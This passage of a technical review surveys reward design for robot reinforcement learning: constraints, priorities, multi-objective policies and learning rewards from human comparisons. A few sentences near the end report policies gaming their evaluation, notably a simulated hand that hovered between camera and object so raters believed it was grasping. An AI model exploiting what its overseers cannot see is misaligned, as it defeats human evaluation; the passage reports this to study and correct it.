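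PPO with multipliers did best on BRUCE, and CaT worked with dozens of constraints on Solo-12, but both failed on Tachyon 3. So a designer whose robot doesn't learn under constraints should try another algorithm before concluding that the limits can't be met. There is still little experience with humanoids. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), which sets separate smoothness limits for the upper and lower body, calls constrained training on humanoid hardware an open challenge.

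### Strict priorities

A lexicographic order ranks policies by the most important objective, such as avoiding falls, and uses the next one, such as speed, only to break ties. Dictionaries order words in the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

Applied strictly, this order ranks standing still above walking at any speed, because a robot that stands still practically never falls and one that walks occasionally does. Among walking policies, one that falls in 0.99% of runs at 0.1 m/s ranks above one that falls in 1% at 1 m/s. That difference of 0.01 percentage points is too small to measure reliably even with 10,000 runs, since an estimated fall rate of 1% would have a standard error of 0.1 percentage points. Estimated fall rates rarely tie exactly, so speed would almost never affect the ranking, and chance would often decide it.

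The usual fix is to set a threshold. If the designer treats all policies that fall in at most 1% of runs as equally safe, the fastest of them ranks first. This is nearly the same as a constraint, except that if no policy meets the threshold, the one with the fewest falls ranks first. A policy that falls in 1.01% of runs still ranks below one that falls in 1%, however much faster it is. An owner who would accept a few more falls for twice the speed needs to weight the two objectives instead.

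One way to train for priorities is to train for the most important objective first, then for the next one under the constraint that the first may get only slightly worse. Another method, constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO), selects one objective at every update. If a cost exceeds its limit by more than a set tolerance, the update only reduces that cost. Otherwise, it only improves the reward. With a limit of 25 and a tolerance of 2, a cost of 28 triggers a cost-reducing update, but a cost of 26 does not, even though it is over the limit. This is the reverse of Munn and colleagues' projection, which gives the task priority over the regularisers.

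In the simulated B1 experiments of *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, CRPO broke no limits in 25,000 time steps but reached only half ROGER's speed. The paper also cites a study in which another four-legged robot trained with CRPO had about 960 violations per 1,000 episodes. It notes that the results depend on the tolerance.

### Tasks written in logic

Some requirements concern the order of events, which neither a limit nor a priority expresses well. Temporal logic adds words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A designer could write "always keep the body above 0.3 metres, and eventually come within 0.5 metres of the charger", and a program can turn the sentence into a score. The score for "always" is the smallest margin during the run, the score for "eventually" is the largest, and "and" gives the smaller of the two. If the body's lowest height was 0.34 metres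 and the robot's closest distance to the charger was 0.2 metres, the margins are 0.04 and 0.3, and the score is 0.04. A positive score means the run met the specification.

Xiao Li, Cristian-Ioan Vasile and Calin Belta used a score of this kind as the reward to teach a Baxter robot to place toast in *Reinforcement Learning With Temporal Logic Rewards* (2017). *Constrained Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Optimality Preservation* (2023) instead adds a supervisor that restricts the agent's behaviour during learning so that it meets a formal specification, and derives the condition under which the best policy stays available.

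The score has no explicit weights and depends only on the worst margin. If one margin is in metres and another in radians, the choice of units determines which is worst, so the units act as weights. The score also isn't final until the run ends, which can make learning from it slow.

### Are limits easier to set than weights?

Hardware limits are easy to set. Kim and colleagues read the permitted joint speeds and torques directly from the file that describes each robot. Their other limits took more judgement. They set the limits on slip and unwanted body movement after looking at training logs, scaled foot clearance to the robot's size, and chose Atlas's hip range after watching online videos of the robot. Huang and colleagues still had to find their energy limit by trial and error, though a number in physical units is easier to adjust sensibly than a weight.

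Roy and colleagues suggest stating limits as the frequency of an event, because such a limit lies between 0 and 1 and the designer knows what it means. But an average can hide a serious fault. In Kim and colleagues' constraint on joint position, each joint outside its range adds one twelfth to the cost of that step, and the limit is 0.025. This would allow one joint to be out of range 30% of the time if the other eleven stayed within theirs. Their gait constraint, with a limit of 0.25, would allow one of the four feet to be wrong all the time. Bora's promotion rule for the humanoid failed for the same reason. The remedy is a separate constraint for each joint or a limit on the worst one, as in CaT.

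Limits can also be impossible to satisfy together, and the training code may give no warning. Suppose the lowest cost the robot can achieve is 30 and the limit is 25. With a step size of 0.01, the multiplier rises by at least 0.05 at every update and reaches at least 50 after a thousand updates, by which time the policy has probably stopped attempting the task. The robot doesn't move, just as when a penalty is too heavy. A multiplier that never stops rising suggests that the limits can't be met, and relaxing them one at a time shows which of them conflict.

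The algorithms also have their own settings. When Kim and colleagues made the barrier ten times gentler, the robot kept such wide margins that it followed commands less well. When they made it ten times sharper, unwanted body movement averaged 0.45, above the limit of 0.35. But one setting worked for all seven robots, so a designer may not need to retune it for each one.

The final value of the multiplier λ gives an estimate of how much a limit reduces task performance. If λ settles at 0.45, relaxing the limit by one unit would increase the return by about 0.45. In the three-gait example with an average limit of 90, the multiplier is 0.0098 per unit of effort, and raising the limit to 100 would let the robot walk in every run. A designer who chose 90 as a rough guess would probably want to know that before keeping it.

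## Training for many trade-offs and choosing one afterwards

A designer who sets weights or limits commits to a trade-off before training and gets one policy from each run. The designer can instead train for a range of weights at once and choose among the resulting behaviours afterwards.

### When a range is worth training

Training for a range of trade-offs helps most when nobody knows the right weights yet, which is common when a policy moves from simulation to hardware. It also helps when the right weights change during use, for example if a delivery robot needs to hurry in the morning and save its battery in the afternoon. Sometimes the people choosing can't judge a reward function but can compare results. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a reservoir, where farmers want water stored for the summer and people on the shore worry about floods.

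Comparing several policies can also show that an acceptable one isn't very good. Hayes and colleagues describe two studies of a clutch that had to engage quickly without losing much torque. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second combined the two objectives in several ways and compared the resulting policies, some of which performed better than the original.

The drawback is that a range of weights is harder to learn than one fixed set. In *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot to carry loose boxes. For the same number of updates, they used twice as many simulated robots and graphics processors for the range as for one fixed set. At that ratio, training for the range takes less computing than training three or more fixed policies.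 If the weights are already settled, training one fixed policy takes less computing and may also give better results. When Alegre and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal weights, the fixed policy learned faster and earned more reward.

### One network that takes the weights as an input

The most direct approach is to train a separate policy for each trade-off. PGMORL (Xu, Tian and colleagues, 2020) keeps a population of policies and uses a prediction model to choose the directions in which to improve them. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues, 2026) points out that this approach needs a separate network for each trade-off. With three or more objectives, that can mean thousands of networks, and users can choose only the trade-offs that are in the population.

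A team that already has separate policies can still use them. In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) start with specialists, such as one policy trained for speed and another for efficiency. They train a new network to copy the specialists' recorded actions, with more emphasis on actions that score well under the desired weights. It is unclear how many fewer samples this takes, because the abstract says 0.001% of what established methods need, while the introduction says those methods use up to 1,000 times more, which would make it 0.1%.

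Most of the recent robot studies train a single preference-conditioned policy, which receives the reward weights as an input alongside the sensor readings. Alegre and colleagues' method, AMOR, trains such a policy to copy recorded human motions. Its seven reward terms cover the upper-body joints, the lower-body joints, the ankles, the positions of the hands and feet, the body's orientation, velocities, and smoothness.

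1. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws seven random weights that add up to 1 and keeps them fixed until the episode ends.
2. The policy receives these weights together with the robot's state and the motion to copy.
3. After each action, the simulator returns seven rewards instead of one. The critic, PPO's second network, predicts a separate return for each term, as in GCR-PPO.
4. The algorithm calculates an advantage for each term, multiplies it by the term's weight and adds up the results. PPO then uses the sum as it would any other advantage.

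Suppose an action improves tracking (an advantage of 0.3) but makes the motion less smooth (−0.2). With weights of 0.8 on tracking and 0.2 on smoothness, its weighted advantage is 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20, so PPO makes the action more likely. With the weights reversed, its weighted advantage is 0.06 − 0.16 = −0.10, so PPO makes it less likely. The policy can learn both responses because it receives the weights as input.

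Each of the seven terms includes the same survival bonus, so that the robot doesn't gain by falling early. The weights add up to 1, so the total bonus is the same whatever weights the algorithm draws.

### Tuning a trained policy on a real robot

AMOR took about five days to train on one graphics card. Alegre and colleagues then adjusted the reward weights on a two-legged robot while it moved. With equal weights, the robot's legs jittered much more during a dance than in simulation. Raising the weight on smoothness reduced the jitter.

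A double pirouette needed different weights at different moments. The team raised the velocity weight at the start, so that the robot built up enough spin, and the smoothness weight towards the end. An earlier controller with fixed weights could not perform the motion. Finding the new settings took about a day, which the team contrasts with five days for every retraining. That comparison somewhat overstates the time saved, because a fixed-weight policy trains faster than AMOR.

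In *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective RL for Integrated Command Tracking and Force Compliance*, Leng, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the user set how readily a humanoid yields when pushed or pulled. One term in the reward function rewards following the commanded velocity, and another rewards moving at a velocity proportional to the external force. The robot, a Booster T1, has no sensor for that force, so a network infers it from recent movements. With all the task weight on compliance, a person could lead the robot with a pull of about 10 newtons, compared with more than 25 when the controller was trained without the compliance term. The comparison shows that the compliance term works, but a policy trained with the same term and fixed weights might have done equally well.

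Mousa, Rachman and colleagues (2026), in *PROMO*, gave the four-legged Unitree Go2 three objectives whose weights the user can adjust: tracking, stability and efficiency. Three more terms, for foot timing, even use of the feet and posture, have fixed weights. On the physical robot, the team compared equal weights with settings that put 80% of the weight on one objective. The table shows averages over five trials per setting, all with the same recorded commands.

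| Emphasis | Position error (m) | Velocity error (m/s) | Energy (joules per metre) | Peak tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 0.534 | 0.444 | 124.6 | 11.2° |
| Efficiency | 0.624 | 0.444 | 102.3 | 10.7° |
| Stability | 0.538 | 0.428 | 132.4 | 9.1° |
| Tracking | 0.405 | 0.493 | 169.6 | 16.1° |

Compared with the balanced setting, emphasising efficiency cut energy use by 18%, emphasising stability cut peak tilt by 19% and emphasising tracking cut position error by 24%. The paper's headline figures are larger (30%, 59% and 39%), but they come from tests where someone drove the robot with a joystick, so the commands weren't identical. Mousa and colleagues say this is, to their knowledge, the first demonstration on a real robot of "semantic" preferences, meaning weights on objectives that an operator understands. The claim needs the word "semantic", because both AMOR and the policy from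 Leng and colleagues had already run on robots with weights as an input.

### How behaviour follows the weights

The table also shows that emphasising the tracking objective reduced the position error and increased the velocity error, even though this objective rewards the robot for matching the commanded velocity and doesn't measure position. The velocity error rose in both joystick tests too, from 0.437 to 0.753 m/s when the robot moved fast. An operator who raised the tracking weight to make the robot's speed more accurate would therefore have made it less accurate. Mousa and colleagues suggest that the velocity error rose because the robot reacts more aggressively to changes in the command.

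The weights were more dependable in simulation. Mousa and colleagues sampled 100 sets of weights and ran each on 1,024 simulated robots for 20 seconds. The rank correlation between an objective's weight and its score averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.77 for tracking to 0.93 for efficiency. The robots fell in 7.5% of runs, mostly at extreme settings. These falls may have occurred partly because training used no weights below 0.1, while the tests covered the full range. If the test weights were uniformly distributed, about half of the sets would include a weight below 0.1.

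Of the 100 behaviours, 67 were not dominated by any of the others. There is no reason to choose any of the remaining 33. The 67 include many near-duplicates. When the team allowed a margin of 1% in the comparison, 37 behaviours remained, and with a margin of 3%, 14 did. Mousa and colleagues reasonably take this as a sign of dense coverage, but it also means that a user has far fewer than 67 noticeably different options.

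The share of non-dominated policies isn't comparable between studies with different numbers of objectives. Alegre and colleagues tried 8,192 sets of weights with AMOR, and every resulting policy was non-dominated, but this is easier to achieve with seven objectives than with three. If scores were random, a given policy would beat another on all three objectives one time in 8, and on all seven only one time in 128.

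Large parts of the range of settings can also be useless. Namura and colleagues' robot carries two stacked boxes on a flat board without edges. A user can set the balance between 17 reward terms for movement and 6 for the boxes. The team tested 21 evenly spaced settings on six kinds of terrain at ten levels of difficulty, with 50 trials for each combination, or 63,000 in all. They compared the results with four policies trained with fixed weights.

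With at least 40% of the weight on the boxes, the settings formed a continuous set of non-dominated trade-offs, and the four fixed policies lay close to part of it. With less, the robot often dropped a box, which ended the trial and so lowered its movement score too. Eight of the 21 settings were therefore worse on both objectives, including the one meant to favour movement most.

Behaviour can also jump between two neighbouring settings, and the form of the reward terms affects whether this happens. Suppose a robot has two terms like those of Leng and colleagues. The operator commands 1 m/s and nobody is pushing, so the compliance term is highest when the robot stands still. With a weight of w on tracking, the reward at speed v is

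w exp(−(1−v)²/s) + (1−w) exp(−v²/s),

where s sets the width of both exponentials. With s at 0.25, as in the three-gait example, the best speed is 0.02 m/s at w = 0.49 and 0.98 m/s at w = 0.51. No setting gives a medium speed. With s at 1, the exponentials overlap more, and the best speed rises smoothly from 0.32 to 0.5 to 0.68 m/s as w goes from 0.4 to 0.5 to 0.6. A designer who wants a gradual control should check the widths before training.

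Across 21 settings, Leng and colleagues' simulated robot shifted fairly gradually from obeying commands to yielding, but they smoothed the errors before plotting them, which could hide a small jump.

### Judging progress when the goals differ

Training a range also complicates the rules that decide when a robot is ready for harder terrain. A robot told to protect its boxes walks cautiously and covers less ground, so a rule based on distance would move it to easier terrain for doing what its weights require. Namura and colleagues instead use two scores from 0 to 1. The movement score measures how far the robot gets, and the box score measures how far it gets before it first drops a box. They combine the scores as

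(movement score)^(movement weight) × (box score)^(box weight).

Suppose a robot drops a box 40% of the way along the course but walks on to the end, so it scores 1 for movement and 0.4 for the boxes. With 90% of the weight on movement, the combined score is 0.4^0.1 = 0.91, which is above the threshold of 0.8, so the robot moves up a level. With 90% on the boxes, it is 0.4^0.9 = 0.44, which is below 0.5, so the robot moves down. But as the paper describes the scores, a cautious robot that keeps its boxes and covers only 40% of the course gets 0.4 for both and moves down whatever its weights.

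The robot receives one large penalty for each box it drops, and the training episode continues without that box. This way, the robot still learns to walk in episodes with a high weight on movement.

### Letting a second policy set the weights

If the best weights change from moment to moment, as in the pirouette, a second policy can choose them. Alegre and colleagues froze AMOR and trained a higher-level policy that outputs only the seven weights. Its reward came from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell simulated movements from recorded human ones, and was higher when the movement looked human. Training AMOR itself on this reward had failed because AMOR lost its variety of movements.

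Over 80,000 simulated episodes of 30 seconds each, the average joint error was 9.55 degrees with the higher-level policy and 10.02 degrees with equal weights. The improvement is modest, about 5%, and the comparison doesn't show whether better constant weights would have done as well.

Namura and colleagues compared adjusting the balance between movement and boxes during a run with keeping it constant. Their second policy updates the balance every 0.08 seconds without any sensor on the boxes. In one run on a 24-degree slope, it put about 95% of the weight on the boxes while the robot stood still, 50–70% on flat ground, 80% on the way up and 90% on the way down. Averaged over nine terrains and loads of zero to three boxes, the robot succeeded in 69.9% of simulated trials with this policy and 73.8% with the best constant setting for each terrain and load, which the team chose in hindsight. A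 constant setting can therefore work at least as well, but the second policy removes the need to find one for each condition.

On the physical robot, the complete system succeeded in 68 of 80 trials on slopes and steps, compared with 54 of 80 for a policy with fixed weights. A gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the changing weights may not be the cause. The two systems also differed in their penalties for dropped boxes, their rules for harder terrain and their amount of simulated experience.

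A designer who adds a second policy still has to choose a trade-off. Namura and colleagues trained their second policy on a fixed weighted sum of reward terms for speed tracking and for the boxes, so the designer had to set those weights.

### Scoring a set of policies

To compare two methods that each produce many policies, researchers usually calculate the hypervolume, which measures how much of the space of possible outcomes the policies dominate. The researcher first picks a reference point that is worse than any policy of interest. With two objectives, each policy covers the rectangle between that point and its own scores, and the hypervolume is the total area covered, with overlaps counted once.

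Take three policies with scores for speed and gentleness of (8, 2), (5, 5) and (2, 8), and a reference point of (0, 0). From 0 to 2 on the speed axis, the covered area is 8 high. From 2 to 5 it is 5 high, and from 5 to 8 it is 2 high. The hypervolume is

2 × 8 + 3 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 37.

Without the middle policy it would be 28, so this policy adds 9. A fourth policy at (4, 4) would add nothing, because (5, 5) dominates it.

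Hypervolume combines quality and variety in one number, so a high value doesn't guarantee that there are several policies to choose from. A single policy at (6.1, 6.1) has a hypervolume of 37.2, slightly more than the three policies together. The reference point can also change which method scores higher. One policy at (5.5, 5.5) scores 30.25 against 28 for the pair (8, 2) and (2, 8) when measured from (0, 0), but the pair scores higher, 288 to 240, when measured from (−10, −10).

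Hypervolume also doesn't depend on which weights produce which policy. If somebody shuffled the weights so that those favoring gentleness produced the fastest policy, the hypervolume would stay the same. It also leaves out everything that isn't among the objectives.

When Mousa and colleagues removed the three fixed terms for foot timing, use of the feet and posture, the hypervolume rose from 0.69 to 0.91. But the share of runs with a fall also rose, from 6.0% to 13.1%, the behaviour matched the weights less well, and settings that emphasised efficiency no longer produced a usable gait. The hypervolume may have risen because a robot that hardly walks uses little energy. In another experiment, they varied a small bonus that encourages different actions under different weights. The strongest bonus gave the highest hypervolume in that experiment, 0.85, but the weakest correlation between weights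 and behaviour, 0.48. They recommend checking falls and this correlation alongside hypervolume.

### More objectives, thinner coverage

Every extra objective multiplies the trade-offs that a policy has to learn. If weights change in steps of 0.1 and add up to 1, there are 11 combinations for two objectives, 66 for three and 8,008 for seven. The policy also gets less training on strong preferences, where one objective far outweighs the rest. When an algorithm draws the weights uniformly, the chance that a particular one of m weights exceeds 0.8 is 0.2^(m−1). That is 20% for two objectives, 4% for three and 0.0064% for seven, or about one episode in 16,000.

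Janwani and colleagues handle this by always including the extreme settings, with all the weight on one objective, among those they train. They also use a hypernetwork, a network that takes the objectives' weights as input and outputs the parameters of a complete policy network. In simulation, they trained the humanoid BRUCE on six objectives: following the commanded velocity, matching reference joint angles, swinging the arms, keeping the arms rigid, saving energy and moving smoothly. Training took about 2 hours and 11 minutes. Some policies that swung the arms made the robot walk faster and more efficiently than those that kept the arms rigid. A designer can see this sort of connection only by comparing policies.

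Janwani and colleagues claim speed-ups of 26 to 271 times over an older hypernetwork method that runs its simulations on ordinary processors, and of up to 19 times over AMOR. These figures come from five simpler simulated tasks and measure the time needed to match the final hypervolume of the worst of the three methods, which can be low. On the hopping task, where the 19-fold speed-up was measured, their method reached that threshold in 53 seconds but took 31 minutes to reach its own best hypervolume, which was about two and a half times as high. On the simplest task, AMOR reached the threshold nearly three times as fast as the new method. The training times of two hours for BRUCE and five days for AMOR are for different robots and tasks, so they are weak evidence about how the methods compare. Janwani and colleagues have not run the BRUCE policies on hardware.

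A designer can also keep the number of objectives small. Mousa and colleagues' reward has 11 terms, but the user adjusts only three weights. When the team turned the three fixed terms into a fourth adjustable objective, the fall rate rose from 6.0% to 21.8%, and the correlation between weights and behaviour dropped from 0.74 to 0.45. Namura and colleagues, who used two objectives, expect four or more objectives to make training much harder.

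When terms are grouped, someone still has to set their scales and weights within each group before training. Mousa and colleagues started from a reward that already produced good walking, and the robot walked worse when they made the stability and efficiency terms two to five times as large. AMOR's scales also came from an earlier controller. A missing term is a bigger problem, because no setting can make up for it. If Bora had trained the humanoid this way without a term for the waist, the robot could have twisted at the waist at every setting. Because these methods train on weighted sums, they also miss compromises where the Pareto front curves inward.

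Someone still has to choose the weights for the objectives after training. With two or three objectives, an operator can try a few settings and watch the robot. Alegre and colleagues did this for a day with seven objectives. People who don't know what weights they want can often say which of two runs they prefer, and an algorithm can estimate the weights from those preferences.

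## Inferring the trade-off from people

A robot normally maximises its reward exactly as the designer wrote it. It could instead treat that reward as evidence about what the designer wants, along with anything else people provide, such as a demonstration or a choice between two videos. An algorithm then estimates the trade-off between objectives from this evidence.

### A written reward as evidence

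In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. Her test maps contain only dirt, grass and the target. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't penalise, and drives through it.

If Alice had thought about lava, she could have added a penalty for it, and the robot would have behaved the same on every test map. Her reward therefore reveals nothing about how she feels about lava. To make this precise, let w̃ be the weights she wrote and w a guess at her true weights. Let φ̃ be the average total of each feature, such as squares of grass crossed, when a robot follows w̃ on the test maps. The method assumes that a designer is more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by her true standards:

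P(w̃ | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃),

where β measures how skilled she is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each guess:

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing her reward. Z(w) sums exp(β w·φ) over the behaviours that all the other rewards she could have written would produce. Without Z(w), a guess that gives every behaviour a high score would look likely.

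No behaviour on the test maps touches lava, so the lava entry is zero in φ̃ and in every φ used to compute Z. The lava weight therefore drops out of the formula, and the robot's uncertainty about it does not change. The robot does learn about the grass weight, because different grass weights would have led to different routes.

This uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot cautious. Suppose each square of dirt has a reward of −1, and lava weights of −10, −1 and 8 are equally likely. A direct route crosses four squares of dirt and two of lava, and a detour crosses ten squares of dirt. The average lava weight is −1, so the direct route has an expected reward of −6, which beats the detour's −10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot choose the route that does best under the worst plausible weights. The direct route then scores −4 − 20 = −24 and the detour still scores −10, so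 the robot takes the detour.

In simulated maps, this robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate detector for each type of terrain. It still avoided lava when it had only 50 raw measurements and no lava detector. It did worse when Alice's reward used the output of a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target.

A cautious robot avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold, as well as bad ones, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that it will need to ask the designer questions. The method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of features the robot can measure. It has to work out how the robot would behave under many different rewards, which can be slow. For a walking robot, training on 1,000 candidate rewards for 20 minutes each would take about two weeks. A policy that takes the weights as an input might shorten this.

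### One reward per environment

A designer who tests a reward in several places often finds that fixing the behaviour in one place breaks it in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combine them afterwards. Averaging the designer's numbers wouldn't work. Doubling every weight leaves the behaviour unchanged, and the weight on vases means nothing in a room without a vase. The method therefore uses the same model of the designer as before, once per environment:

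P(w | w̃₁, …, w̃_N) ∝ P(w) × P(w̃₁ | w) × … × P(w̃_N | w).

A guess at the weights is likely only if, judged by those weights, each of the designer's rewards leads to good behaviour in the environment it was written for. The robot then plans with the average of the likely weights.

The team tested this with 30 people on a gridworld and 60 people on a simulated seven-joint arm that had to move around a table, a vase and a person. Participants used sliders to set the weights, once for all environments together and once for each environment separately. Averaged over the two studies, separate design took 51% less time and led to 70% less regret (the true reward lost compared with the best possible behaviour) in new environments. Participants also found separate design much easier. Applying the inference step to the single joint reward also reduced regret in the gridworld, but separate design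 still did better, so part of the benefit came from dividing up the work.

The advantage of separate design depends on how the problem divides. In follow-up studies on the gridworld with five types of terrain, it helped when each map contained three or four of them. The two methods performed about equally with two types per map, where the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, where the designer had to balance everything on every map. The time saving was clear with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, although regret stayed lower with separate design.

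Ratner and colleagues showed participants the path the robot should take. A real designer has to decide what good behaviour is while setting the weights, which may be the harder part. The method also assumes that the separate rewards all reflect one true reward, which isn't always so. The four-legged Solo-12 climbed well only when its style limits were restricted to flat ground, so a designer who wrote one reward for flat ground and another for stairs might want two different trade-offs.

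### Estimating weights from comparisons

To estimate weights from people's choices between two runs, an algorithm needs a model of how they choose. The usual one is the logistic formula that the test-driven method applied to its ranked trajectories, which can also be written as

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·(φ_A − φ_B))),

where φ_A and φ_B contain the total of each reward term in the two runs. If the weighted totals are equal, either choice is equally likely, and the larger the difference, the more predictable the choice.

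Suppose a robot has two terms, tracking and smoothness, and the current estimate of both weights is 0.5. Run A has 2 more units of tracking than run B and 1 less of smoothness. The weighted difference is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the model gives A a 62% chance of being chosen. The person chooses B. To make that answer more likely, the algorithm moves the weights against the difference, in proportion to the probability it had given A:

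w ← (0.5, 0.5) − 0.1 × 0.62 × (2, −1) = (0.376, 0.562),

with a step size of 0.1. The probability of choosing A falls to 55%. If the person had chosen A, the algorithm would have multiplied by 0.38 instead of 0.62 and moved the weights the other way, because an expected answer carries less information.

In *Promptable Behaviors*, Hwang, Weihs and colleagues used this model for a simulated household robot that searches for objects. They first trained one policy that accepts weights on five objectives: saving time, taking short paths, exploring the house, seeing many objects and staying safe. They then estimated the weights for scenarios such as searching quietly while a child sleeps. Besides comparing pairs of runs, they tried comparing two groups of runs, each produced with its own set of weights, to make the difference easier to see. They also tried estimating the weights from a demonstration,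 by finding those that make the policy most likely to act the same way, and from a written instruction, which they used ChatGPT to turn into weights.

The table gives the cosine similarity between the estimated weights and weights chosen by experts, where 1 means the same proportions. In a separate test, five people saw a scenario and two runs. The last column shows how often they picked the run that used the weights for that scenario, compared with 50% for guessing.

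| Input | Amount | Similarity to experts' weights | Correct run picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 1 | 0.71 | 55.6% |
| Pairs of runs | 50 | 0.36 | 55.2% |
| Pairs of runs | 500 | 0.90 | not reported |
| Groups of two runs | 25 | 0.94 | 65.0% |
| Groups of five runs | 10 | 0.86 | 58.8% |
| Written instruction | 1 | 0.61 | 60.0% |

People watch 100 runs whether they compare 50 pairs of single runs, 25 pairs of two-run groups or ten pairs of five-run groups, so grouping made much better use of their time. The estimate from 50 single-run pairs was worse than setting all the weights equal without asking anyone. With five weights that can't be negative, equal weights always have a similarity of at least 0.45 to the experts' weights. The written instruction did well for a single sentence, but with five judges, differences of a few percentage points could be chance.

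### Learning the whole reward from short clips

Estimating weights requires a list of terms. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, instead trained a neural network to produce the reward directly from the robot's observations and actions. The process has three parts that run at the same time:

1. The policy trains on the network's current reward.
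2. A person compares pairs of clips of the policy's behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
3. The network adjusts its reward to predict the person's choices, using the logistic model.

On eight simulated robot tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons, each taking a few seconds, nearly matched those trained on the real reward. A one-legged robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that a reward the team spent two hours writing for the same trick produced a less elegant flip.

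Christiano and colleagues also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, so every answer has a probability of at least 5%. Without this assumption, a weighted difference of 10 would give the opposite answer a probability of 1 in 22,000, and a single misclick could change the reward a lot. The assumption covers only random errors, and *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for these methods, notes that inference may suffer if people's errors are systematic.

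### What raters can't see

In one experiment, people were supposed to reward a simulated robot hand for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. According to OpenAI, the team fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth. The evaluators needed this better evidence because they had honestly reported what the video showed, and more people watching the same video would have made the same mistake.

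Some qualities can't be seen on video. The benchmark tasks that Christiano and colleagues used normally penalise high torque, but the team removed that penalty because people couldn't see torque. On a real robot, high torque would still cause damage. The designer can keep torque and joint limits as written penalties or constraints and ask people only about the qualities they can see.

Short clips also rarely show infrequent events. If a robot falls once every ten minutes, a two-second clip has about a 1-in-300 chance of showing a fall, and 700 comparisons of two clips each would include about five falls. A fall rate measured over long test runs is therefore much better evidence about safety than the raters' choices.

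### A language model as the rater

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, had a language model, GPT-5-mini, compare runs of a simulated Unitree Go2 using the numbers recorded from each run. The model compared the runs on velocity tracking, stability and smoothness, with a separate prompt for each. They trained a network on these comparisons to give one score per objective, then trained the policy on a weighted sum of the scores. On four kinds of terrain, the robot followed speed commands at least as well as one trained on a hand-designed reward.

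Asking about one objective at a time made the answers more reliable. The team checked the rankings against the hand-designed reward, or against the matching part of it.

| Question | Agreement with the hand-designed reward |
|---|---|
| Which run is better overall? | 63% |
| Three objectives, one prompt | velocity 67%, stability 67%, smoothness 98% |
| Three objectives, separate prompts, several answers each | velocity 88%, stability 76%, smoothness 98% |

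A language model can read the change between successive actions, which a person watching a video can't. But a program could calculate that change, or the velocity error, exactly. Comparisons by a language model seem more promising for qualities that nobody can write as a formula, but this experiment didn't test any.

The MAPL team set the trade-off between objectives by hand instead of inferring it. They weighted velocity at 1.5, stability at 1.0 and smoothness at 0.1, and raised the smoothness weight to 0.25 on stairs and obstacles. Three weights are still easier to set than the ten in the hand-designed reward.

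The policy also learned much better when its reward was the change in score from one step to the next, rather than the score itself. In a run that never ends, the discounted total of these changes is (1 − γ) times the discounted total of the scores, minus the starting score. Both rewards therefore rank policies the same way, so the improvement must have come either from easier learning or from runs that end, where rewarding the change gives the final score far more weight than the others.

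### Accurate rewards that train bad policies

A learned reward can predict people's choices almost perfectly and still lead to very poor behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward networks on 52,326 comparisons for three simulated arm tasks. A program that used the true reward supplied the answers, so human error played no part. The team then trained policies on both the learned and the true rewards.

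| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These poor policies scored higher under the learned rewards than the policies trained on the true reward did, so the rewards themselves were wrong and a better search would not have helped.

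In the feeding task, for example, let x be the distance from the spoon to the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The right reward increases as |x| shrinks. Nearly all the compared runs stayed in front of the face, where x and |x| are equal, so the network could predict the answers just as well by rewarding a lower x. Under that reward, a spoon 20 centimetres behind the head (x = −20) scores better than one at the mouth (x = 0), so a robot trained on it moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

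The learned reward's accuracy was tested on runs similar to those in its training data. Policy training then searches for the behaviour with the highest reward, which is often one that nobody has compared. A small error in the reward for that behaviour can matter more than many correct predictions elsewhere. Tien and colleagues found that accuracy on held-out comparisons was not strongly correlated with the quality of the resulting policy, and that higher accuracy sometimes came with worse performance.

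One remedy is to keep asking people for comparisons as the policy changes. A person who sees the spoon go behind the head will prefer almost any other clip, and that choice can be used to correct the network. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the agents sometimes behaved bizarrely. In the video game Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies.

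A designer can also limit the network's inputs. On the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun, partly because the network could reward joint speeds, which had nothing to do with the goal. Removing such irrelevant inputs improved the policy drastically. Estimating a few weights on a list of known terms, as Hwang and colleagues did, restricts the reward further. If the list contains |x| but not x, no set of answers can produce a reward for going behind the head. The drawback is that the reward can't include anything missing from the list.

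### Motion priors in place of style terms

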